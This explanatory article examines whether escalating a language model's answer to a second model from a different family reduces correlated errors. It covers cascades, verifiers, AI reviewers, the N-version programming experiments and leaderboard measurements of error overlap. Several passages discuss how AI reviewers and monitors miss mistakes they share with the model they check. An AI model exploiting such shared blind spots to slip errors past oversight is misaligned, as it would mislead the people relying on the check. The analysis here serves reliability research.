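# Same-family and cross-family escalation in language-model systems: does a model of different lineage reduce correlated failure?

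## Escalation, model families and shared failure

Many products built on large language models use more than one model. When the first model's answer looks doubtful, the system passes the query or the answer to a second model, which answers again or reviews the first answer. This step is called escalation. It helps only if the second model is right where the first is wrong, and there is some reason to doubt that it will be when the two models have a common origin.

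Suppose a coding assistant runs on Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is smaller and cheaper than the company's Claude Opus. A user asks for a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times. Sonnet designs one that would start and immediately exit without running any jobs, a fault that GitHub reported in April 2026 from tests of its own assistant. The system can then send the design to Opus or to a GPT model from OpenAI.

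Escalation is meant to provide more capability at a tolerable price. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet or the even smaller Haiku works through a task and consults the larger Opus only when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably settle. Opus reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never calls tools or writes to the user. The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the customer pays Opus rates for a short text and lower rates for the rest. Anthropic's stated aims are intelligence and cost, and it makes no claim about mistakes that Sonnet and Opus might share.

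Escalating to a model from a different family is meant to bring in a model that makes different mistakes. Rubber Duck, a feature of GitHub's assistant Copilot CLI, used GPT-5.4 to review a Claude model's plans and code. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". A blind spot here is a kind of mistake that a model makes regularly and also overlooks when it reads the result. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with a Claude model reviewing the work of GPT models, and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. Because the pairing runs both ways, GitHub's case can't depend on one developer having better models.

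But that case considers only a model that checks itself and a reviewer from another developer. It leaves out a reviewer like Opus, which is a different model from Sonnet but probably a close relative. GitHub compared Sonnet plus a GPT-5.4 reviewer with Sonnet alone and Opus alone, and reported no run with Opus as the reviewer. The GPT reviewer caught the scheduler fault, but we do not know whether a Claude reviewer would have caught it too.

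### Three jobs for a second model

"Asking a second model" covers several arrangements, and a shared mistake does its damage differently in each.

In a cascade, the second model's answer replaces the first's. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes the usual form, in which a small, fast model answers first and the system escalates to a larger one only when the estimated quality is too low. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) states the rule formally. For a query *x*, model *i* produces an answer and a confidence score *sᵢ(x)*. If the score falls below a threshold *τᵢ*, the query moves on to model *i* + 1; otherwise the system returns the answer. The last model always answers, whatever its confidence score. The score compared with the threshold is called the deferral score, and many systems compute it from the probabilities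 that the model assigned to its own tokens.

*Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out that when a cascade rejects the first model's answer, it only calls another fallible model. Bouchard orders the models by price and does not assume that more expensive models are more accurate. Escalation improves accuracy when the second model corrects a wrong answer, and reduces it when the second model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In all other cases, including when both models are wrong, escalation adds the cost of a second call without changing accuracy.

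Unlike a cascade, a router picks one model for each query before any model has answered, using the query itself and perhaps information about the models. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a cascade incurs the cost of the small model on every query, while a router that picks the large model avoids that cost. A pure router never passes a query to a second model, so a second model cannot repeat the first one's mistake. According to Moslem and Kelleher, production systems often combine routing and cascading, which makes such repeated mistakes possible.

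A verifier judges an answer but does not supply one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict example. Two model calls propose quotations that support or refute a claim, and ordinary code checks that each quotation occurs in the evidence. Another model call, the auditor, then reads the quotations without seeing who proposed them or whether they are meant to support or refute the claim. The code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's, and if no finding survives, the procedure abstains. The auditor can only block an answer or let it through. If the auditor and proposer misread a passage in the same way, the wrong finding goes through with the auditor's approval, which is arguably worse than no check.

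A reviewer lists faults but does not fix them. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes the job as finding blind spots, design flaws and substantive issues. The model that produced the work then reads the criticism and revises. This adds a second point of failure, because that model may dismiss a valid criticism. When the two models share a blind spot, the reviewer still returns a list, but the real fault is not on it.

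These categories overlap slightly. Anthropic's advisor returns more than a list of faults, since it gives a plan or a correction, but the smaller model still carries it out and writes the final answer.

Whether a second model can catch a mistake also depends on how the system decides when to call it. In Anthropic's arrangement, the smaller model decides, so a mistake it makes with full confidence never reaches Opus, and the advisor's lineage makes no difference. Copilot may call its reviewer at set points (after drafting a plan, after a complex implementation, and after writing tests but before running them), as well as when the first model gets stuck or the user asks. The set points can expose a confident mistake to the reviewer. A cascade falls between these two designs, but a confidently wrong answer tends to get a high deferral score, so the system keeps it.

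### Outages and wrong answers

Engineers also keep a second model ready in case the first stops responding. They call switching to it failover or fallback. This is easy to confuse with escalation because both are configured in much the same way, as a list of models in order of preference.

OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through one interface. Several hosting companies often serve the same model, and if one returns an error, OpenRouter tries the same model on the next host. If every host fails and the customer has supplied a list of fallback models, OpenRouter moves to the next model on the list. The triggers in OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* are downtime, rate limits, prompts too long for the model and moderation flags. A fluent but false answer doesn't trigger a fallback, because it arrives with the code for a successful request. OpenRouter advises customers to validate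 responses themselves where correctness matters.

A model from the same family is often enough for this purpose. In LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the manual page of a widely used software library, the first example has one GPT model backing up another. A system may also switch models because the first one refused a request, again without anyone having found a wrong answer. Anthropic offers a setting that reruns a declined request on another model, which the company recommends for that category of refusal.

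Models share outages for different reasons than they share mistakes. On 23 November 2026 a single fault raised error rates across Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models for 1 hour 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). A customer who used Opus as the backup for Sonnet had no reliable backup that morning. Another developer's model would have been safer, but different developers' models can also fail at about the same time. On 3 September ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down within hours of each other, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that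 also affected "compute partners". No public information confirmed a common cause.

Whether services go down together depends on their data centres and network routes, not on how their models were trained. Running the same model on two hosts protects well against outages but hardly at all against wrong answers. The reverse is true of running two models of unrelated lineage in one data centre.

### Families and lineages

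A model's lineage consists of the weights it started from (the numbers that training adjusts), the data it learned from, any teacher models whose output it learned from, and the developer that built it. Lineage is a matter of fact, though developers often keep it secret. A family is a group of models that people treat as related, so its boundaries depend on who defines it.

The most familiar related models are the different sizes in one release, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A shared version number does not reveal how much training the models share, though this is sometimes public. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models give in when a user pushes back, includes Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and cautions that all three derive from one parent. Differences between them therefore understate what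 separate training runs at those sizes might show. Successive generations, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, are also related. The newer model may be trained further from the older one's weights, or trained from scratch on much the same data by staff with the same habits, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

Fine-tuned descendants, which are finished models trained further for a new purpose, are easier to place. Two of Meta's models seem to be related in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which also accepts images, as based on a text-only sibling. At the extreme, a system may hold many adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one base model. Moslem and Kelleher treat routing among such adapters as a neighbouring topic and restrict their survey to independently trained models. That restriction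 is sensible for a survey, but a buyer can't easily apply it from product names alone.

A distilled model can derive from two companies' models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a set of such students, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its starting weights came from Alibaba's Qwen line, and its training text came from DeepSeek's own R1. It is therefore a Qwen model by starting weights but a DeepSeek model by teacher and developer.

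Researchers have no agreed definition of "same family". Kim and colleagues treat company and base architecture (the underlying design of the network) as two separate kinds of relatedness, but they had consistent information on architecture only for open models, since developers of closed models often don't disclose it. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, groups models by architecture and finds signs of sub-families within the groups, such as the different sizes of Qwen2.5. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily compressed small models, lists the differences between families as training data, instruction-tuning recipe, the provider of the build and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). GitHub's "different family" in practice means a different developer.

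So one study can classify a pair of models as cross-family while another classifies the same pair as same-family, and the two studies' results can't simply be combined. Models that differ in every publicly known respect may also share ancestry. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a model from the company Writer whose wrong answers coincided almost completely, and they knew of no public statement connecting the two. Establishing descent from the models themselves requires separate methods.

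### The two claims

Two models have correlated failures when they are both wrong on the same queries more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Suppose each model misses 20 questions in 100. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 4, so escalating to the second model could correct about 16 of the first model's 20 errors. If they both miss 12, escalation could correct at most 8, even though each model's error rate is still 20%.

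Some of this overlap occurs regardless of lineage because hard questions are hard for most models, and Bouchard treats this shared difficulty as a separate factor. Two models can also fail on the same question with either the same wrong answer or different ones. A cascade that returns the second model's answer is wrong in both cases. But a verifier may still catch the error if it would have made a different mistake, while it will probably approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

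The advice to escalate across families rests on two claims: that related models share so many errors that a second model from the same family will tend to repeat the first one's, and that a model of different lineage will avoid a useful part of them. The first claim could be true and the second false if unrelated models fail on the same inputs as related ones. Even if both are true, the advice could be bad for a particular system, because the available model from another family might be so much weaker than the available one from the same family that it adds more errors than it avoids.

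That last possibility makes the claims hard to test. Replacing Sonnet's Opus reviewer with a GPT model changes the lineage, but very likely changes the capability too, and either could explain a better result. Pavlíček and colleagues had a related problem in an earlier study, where one small model filled every role and they could not separate the limits of a small model from the errors the roles shared. In their later study they therefore varied the two separately, using a larger model of the same family as the auditor in one arrangement and a model of another family, in the same size class, in another.

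## How error overlap and accuracy decide what a second model adds

The effects of lineage and capability are easier to separate by calculation than by experiment. For a pair of models, the calculation requires the first model's error rate *a*, the second model's error rate *b*, and the correlation φ between their errors.

### The joint error rate and the recovery rate

Take a set of queries with known answers and give each model a record, with a 1 for every query it gets wrong and a 0 for every query it gets right. The average of the first model's record is *a*, and the variance of a record of ones and zeros with that average is *a*(1 − *a*). The second model's record has average *b* and variance *b*(1 − *b*). Let *J* be the joint error rate, meaning the share of queries that both models get wrong. If the errors were independent, *J* would equal *ab*. The difference *J* − *ab* is the covariance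 of the two records, and φ is that covariance over the product of the two standard deviations:

φ = (*J* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Solving for *J* gives the joint error rate:

*J* = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Of the first model's errors, the second gets *a* − *J* right. As a share of *a*, this is the recovery rate:

1 − *J*/*a* = (1 − *b*) − φ√((1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)/*a*)

If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it corrects the first model's mistakes at its own overall accuracy, 1 − *b*, where *b* is its error rate. Any positive correlation between their errors lowers the share it corrects.

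The φ in these formulas must be calculated directly from the ones and zeros. Some studies report a tetrachoric correlation instead, which estimates how strongly two hidden continuous quantities behind the records are related and tends to be higher. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78 and an average φ of 0.53 on the same set of mathematics problems. Using 0.78 in the formulas would overstate the overlap.

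Suppose the first model gets 20% of queries wrong and the second 10%. The values of φ are the mean correlations Chen measured on a mix of benchmarks, 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them. The error rates are invented, so the results don't describe any real pair of models. All percentages except the recovery rate are shares of all queries.

| Second model | Its error rate | φ | Both wrong | Recovery rate | First right, second wrong |
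|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.528 | 8.3% | 58% | 1.7% |
| Other family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.459 | 7.5% | 62% | 2.5% |
| Other family, slightly weaker | 12% | 0.459 | 8.4% | 58% | 3.6% |

The equally accurate model from another family corrects about 4 more of every 100 mistakes than the related model does. It loses that advantage if its error rate rises to about 11.9%. In this example, a drop of about two percentage points in accuracy offsets the entire benefit of the unrelated model's lower correlation.

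Both recovery rates are also far below the 90% that independent errors would give. The lowest possible rate here is 50%, which occurs when the first model also makes every mistake the second one makes. Even then φ is only 0.67, because two models with different error rates can't fail on exactly the same items. A φ of about 0.5 is roughly three quarters of the maximum for these error rates.

### When overlap matters

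If the system escalates every query and always returns the second model's answer, its accuracy is the second model's accuracy, and overlap is irrelevant. A second model with less overlap corrects more of the first one's mistakes, but it also replaces more right answers with wrong ones. It corrects *a* − *J* of the queries and spoils *b* − *J*, so the net gain is *a* − *b* whatever *J* is. In the table, the related model corrects 11.7% of queries and spoils 1.7%, while the equally accurate unrelated one corrects 12.5% and spoils 2.5%, so both gain 10 points. A buyer with such a system should choose the most accurate second model, regardless of lineage, and probably stop paying for the first model.

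Overlap starts to matter when escalation is selective. A perfect deferral score would escalate every wrong answer and no right ones. The system would then fail only when both models are wrong, so its error rate would be *J*, which is 8.3% with the related model and 7.5% with the equally accurate unrelated one. Both rates are lower than the second model's error rate alone, because the system keeps the first model's right answers to questions the second would have missed.

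Real deferral scores are imperfect. Let *h* be the share of the first model's wrong answers that the system escalates, and *f* the share of its right answers that it escalates. If the score is otherwise unrelated to whether the second model will succeed, the system's error rate is

(1 − *h*)*a* + *fb* + (*h* − *f*)*J*

The effect of overlap is proportional to *h* − *f*, which measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. If the system escalates at random, *h* equals *f* and overlap again has no effect. If it escalates 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the unrelated model's advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 percentage points.

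Some systems run both models on every query and treat disagreement as an alarm, perhaps sending the query to a person. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong models always agree, so the alarm misses every query that both get wrong, a share *J* of the total. When many wrong answers are possible, it misses only the queries on which both give the same wrong answer. With less overlap, the alarm catches more errors but is also false more often. In the example, false alarms occur on 2.5% of queries, compared with 1.7% with the related model.

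When a model judges another's answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results, the analysis is the same as for the alarm. φ is only a rough guide if the model instead reads and assesses the answer, because spotting a mistake in an answer is a different task from solving the problem correctly.

Zietsman (2026) describes a code-writing model and a reviewer from the same family as "two samples from the same prior", where a prior is roughly the expectations a model brings from training. A reviewer from another family has a different prior but still lacks a specification of what the code should do. In one test, four models from three families looked for planted bugs without a specification. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught it in all five runs. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed it every time, and Claude gave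 the swapped figures as the rule. No model caught a violation of a medical coding rule. The test had only five bugs, chosen to suit the hypothesis, and Zietsman calls the results directional.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers argued about the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from one specification, every version runs on every input, and a voter returns the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again, now that language models make programs cheap to produce.

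By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in safety-critical systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In Swedish State Railways' system around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Because both systems responded only to disagreement, neither could respond to a mistake that both programs made.

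In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All worked from the same specification, for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

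Each of the 27 programs was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

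Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. As a backup for version 8, version 20 would have had a recovery rate of zero. The φ for this pair works out to only 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 inputs that version 8 handled correctly.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect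 of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, later studied a related trade-off, in which debugging improves each version but may reduce the differences between them.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those was identical.

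In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also pointed out that a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities had rejected independence. Kelly took part in that experiment, and he and Knight both co-wrote its published report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

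The reply is one side's account, but its case on independence seems stronger. The critics had a better point about realism. Students wrote these short programs, and nobody had shown whether professional teams under a stricter process would share fewer failures. Using several versions still helped in the experiment. By Knight and Leveson's own figures, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote of three, a large improvement but much smaller than independence would predict for typical trios.

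### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation that needs no contact between the programmers. Imagine all the programs that developers might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of them that would fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that users send, the probability that both fail is

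average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independent programs would fail together at a rate equal to the square of the average. Because the variance is never negative, the actual programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult. The variance has the same role as the φ term in the joint-error formula.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, just as one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult.

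The effect can be much larger than that. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the model, both fail on 0.37%, which is over a hundred times higher. Most of the failures occur on two rare inputs that most programs get wrong.

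Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The probability that a program from each method fails on the same input is

average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

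The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The pair would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. The correlation was positive in the data from the 27 programs, and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors.

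Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the two single-method pairs do on average. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, the average of θ_Aθ_B is at most halfway between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair may still do worse than the better single-method pair. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B produces much less reliable programs, an A program may be safer paired with another A program, even though B programs mostly fail on different inputs. The weaker unrelated model in the table loses its advantage for the same reason.

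### From programs to model families

Much of this also applies to language models, where a family corresponds to a method and a model to a program. The joint-error formula applies unchanged because it requires only a record of each model's right and wrong answers. Hard questions produce some overlap even between unrelated models, so a positive φ alone does not indicate common descent. A test that mixes very easy questions with very hard ones will raise φ for almost any pair. To measure the effect of lineage, researchers have to compare related and unrelated pairs on the same questions.

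Averages do not determine how a particular pair will behave. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, make this point about both earlier reliability models, which describe what to expect from a randomly chosen pair. Versions 8 and 20, for example, depart far from the average. A buyer also has one particular pair of language models, and its overlap may differ a good deal from the mean for related or unrelated models.

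The comparison is weaker on how the versions are produced. The model of varying difficulty assumes that each program is a separate draw from the population, and the students did at least work separately. Models in one family may share starting weights and most of their training data, which makes them more like edited copies of one program, so their errors can overlap more than varying difficulty alone would produce. Even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text or from one another's output, so they aren't fully separate draws either.

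The theory also deals mainly with systems that work if either version works. In a nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, either of two programs can order a shutdown. The system misses a dangerous condition only when both programs miss it, so its failure rate is *J*. A cascade reaches *J* only with a perfect deferral score, because it has no other reliable way to identify which of two conflicting answers is right.

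A faulty program fails every time it is given the same input in the same circumstances, but many language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on a second attempt. Retrying the first model might therefore fix some of the errors that a second model would fix, at a lower price, and a fair test of escalation would include that option.

Joint failures are easier to measure in language models than in safety-critical software, because language models make mistakes often enough for a buyer to count joint errors directly on a graded sample of queries. Safety-critical programs fail so rarely that joint failures are hard to observe. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability such software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently.

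## Measured error overlap within and between families

Some public leaderboards release every model's answer to every question, so researchers can count the mistakes that models share. Kim and colleagues used two of them. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard 2 provided answers from 349 openly available models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that also covers closed models, provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. For a third dataset, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

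One study counted how often each pair of models on a leaderboard chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. On average, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM, compared with 12.7% and 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement exceeded the chance rate for every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the HELM pairs.

This measure ignores how often two models are wrong together, so it bears more on verifiers and disagreement alarms than on cascades.

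The researchers subtracted a human's rating of each résumé from each model's rating and correlated the differences, because résumé ratings have no wrong options to count. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. Some of that may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

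Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement when the other characteristics stay the same. The baseline pair in the table comes from two different companies and has average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the two models also have different base architectures. The last row combines the regression's three accuracy terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. For the résumés, accuracy means matching the human ratings.

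| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pair | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no such term | no such term |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

On the Hugging Face data, a baseline pair of unrelated models agrees on about 40% of its shared errors, which is 27 points above chance. A pair with the same company and architecture agrees on about 54%. That 14-point increase is sizeable, but smaller than the baseline pair's margin over chance.

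On HELM, a shared company adds only 2 points, while high accuracy in both models adds nearly 14. The company effect is small even though it should include some of the effect of shared architecture, for which the HELM regression has no term. The mix of models may be one reason for the contrast with the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many models that individuals fine-tuned from somebody else's, so a shared architecture there often means shared starting weights as well.

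On Hugging Face, agreement also falls by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size, roughly a third of the amount by which sharing a company raises it. Same-family escalation usually pairs a small model with a large one, so their errors should overlap somewhat less than those of two same-family models of equal size.

The standard errors are tiny, around 0.001 to 0.005 for the leaderboards, and I would not take them at face value.

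The 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. In a regression on sets of three models, Chen found that ignoring this kind of repetition made intervals about three times too narrow. The Hugging Face effects are large enough to remain statistically significant after such a correction, but the HELM company effect might not be.

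The regression is also of little use for judging any particular pair of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, or all but about four of roughly 3,100. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B, which are openly related, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. A buyer seeking a second opinion on text-unicorn from another developer's model could have chosen Palmyra, which the regression also treats as unrelated to text-unicorn.

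### Grouping models by their wrong answers

In an earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) started from the errors and checked whether families emerged. He used the published answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, he counted matching wrong answers and calculated how many standard deviations the count was above chance. The lowest score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so even the least similar pair matched more often than random choice would explain.

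He then used a clustering algorithm to group the models with the most similar errors. Anthropic's models formed one group. The larger Llama models formed another, and the smaller Llama models formed a third with Mathstral, a mathematics model. The broadest split was between proprietary and open models.

The groups do not match model lineage exactly. Llama 3 70B Instruct differed sharply from every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base model Llama 3 70B. A second clustering method gave less distinct groups, and Bradley advises against reading the tree quantitatively. His score also grows with the number of shared errors, so two weak models can score higher than two strong ones with the same rate of agreement.

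*Hidden Clones* repeated the exercise in 2026 with models that answer questions about images. The algorithm received only the error correlations and the number of families, eight. Its groups matched the real families with a score of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The errors therefore contain some information about family, but not enough to sort every model correctly.

### CAPA and the capability trend

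Measuring agreement only when both models are wrong leaves out the questions that only one model misses, and the error correlation φ counts two different wrong answers as the same failure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which avoids both problems.

If two models each miss 20 of 100 four-option questions, and both miss 12 of the same ones, then both are right on 72. If they also choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12, they give the same answer on 81 questions, so their observed agreement is 0.81.

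Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When both are wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 0.013 to the 0.64 and gives an expected agreement of 0.653.

CAPA is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

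(0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

If the models had chosen the same wrong option on only 4 of the 12 questions, CAPA would be 0.31, but φ would still be 0.5.

The full version replaces each model's final choice with the probabilities it gives to the options. If one model gives a question's two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, answers drawn from those probabilities would match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Observed agreement is the average of this probability over all questions. Expected agreement uses the average probability a model gives to the right option instead of its accuracy. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would.

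Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own band, so that shared descent would not distort the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects.

The trend also appeared in a measure based only on whether models were right or wrong on the same questions. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities stayed flat, with a lot of variation, but it does not adjust for accuracy, so this exception does not seem to weaken the finding much.

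Each comparison is between models of similar accuracy, so the trend applies most directly when one developer's flagship model reviews another's. If the trend holds for current models, switching developers reduces error overlap less among flagship models than among weaker ones. In a typical cascade, the second model is much stronger than the first, and the accuracy bands contain few such pairs.

### Error correlations in recent models

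Chen measured φ directly for 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 480 questions from four fairly easy benchmarks, φ averaged 0.528 for pairs from the same developer and 0.459 for pairs from different developers. The earlier worked example used these averages. On 200 harder questions from MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380.

With the error rates from that example, a model from the same family would correct 66% of the mistakes on the harder set, and an equally accurate model from another developer would correct 67%.

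Even that gap of 0.022 could easily be due to chance. The pool contains three models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one from each of the other six developers, so only 9 of the 105 pairs share a developer. A single φ of about 0.4, measured on 200 questions, has a standard error of very roughly 0.06. The gap of 0.069 on the easier questions is better evidence, but it still depends on the same nine pairs.

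Those nine pairs do resemble real escalation. Each of the three developers contributes an expensive, a mid-priced and a cheap model, so every same-developer pair crosses a price tier, like Haiku and Opus. Differences in accuracy between tiers limit the maximum φ, so the comparison may slightly understate the effect of lineage.

*Hidden Clones* reports a larger gap for its image models, with an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them over 136 pairs. If both models in a pair missed 20% of questions, the second would correctly answer 26% of the questions the first missed if they were from the same family, and 38% if they were from different families.

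Pairs of models also vary a lot around these averages. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found pairwise correlations from about 0.38 to 0.65, a range roughly four times as wide as the larger of Chen's two family gaps.

### Other sources of overlap

Several features of a test can also raise error overlap, but most raise it for all pairs of models, so they do not readily explain why related pairs overlap more than unrelated ones on the same questions.

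Chen acknowledges that benchmarks most models have nearly mastered inflate φ, because the few remaining errors fall on the same hard questions. The wider family gap appeared on such a benchmark. Chen suggests that families specialise by subject, so the resemblance within a family shows most on tests that cover several subjects. To check whether difficulty explained the capability trend, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

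If related models tend to be similarly accurate, that alone could produce a false family effect. Kim and colleagues control for accuracy in their regression and still find a company effect on both leaderboards. The correlations in *Hidden Clones* and in Chen's comparison are raw averages, so similar accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation for them.

Multiple-choice questions affect the two main measures in opposite ways. With few wrong options, models often choose the same one by chance, which raises agreement when both are wrong. Lucky guesses make some correct answers random, which lowers φ. Chen found an average φ of 0.53 on mathematics problems without answer options and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. The subjects and model pools differed, but errors clearly correlate even without answer options.

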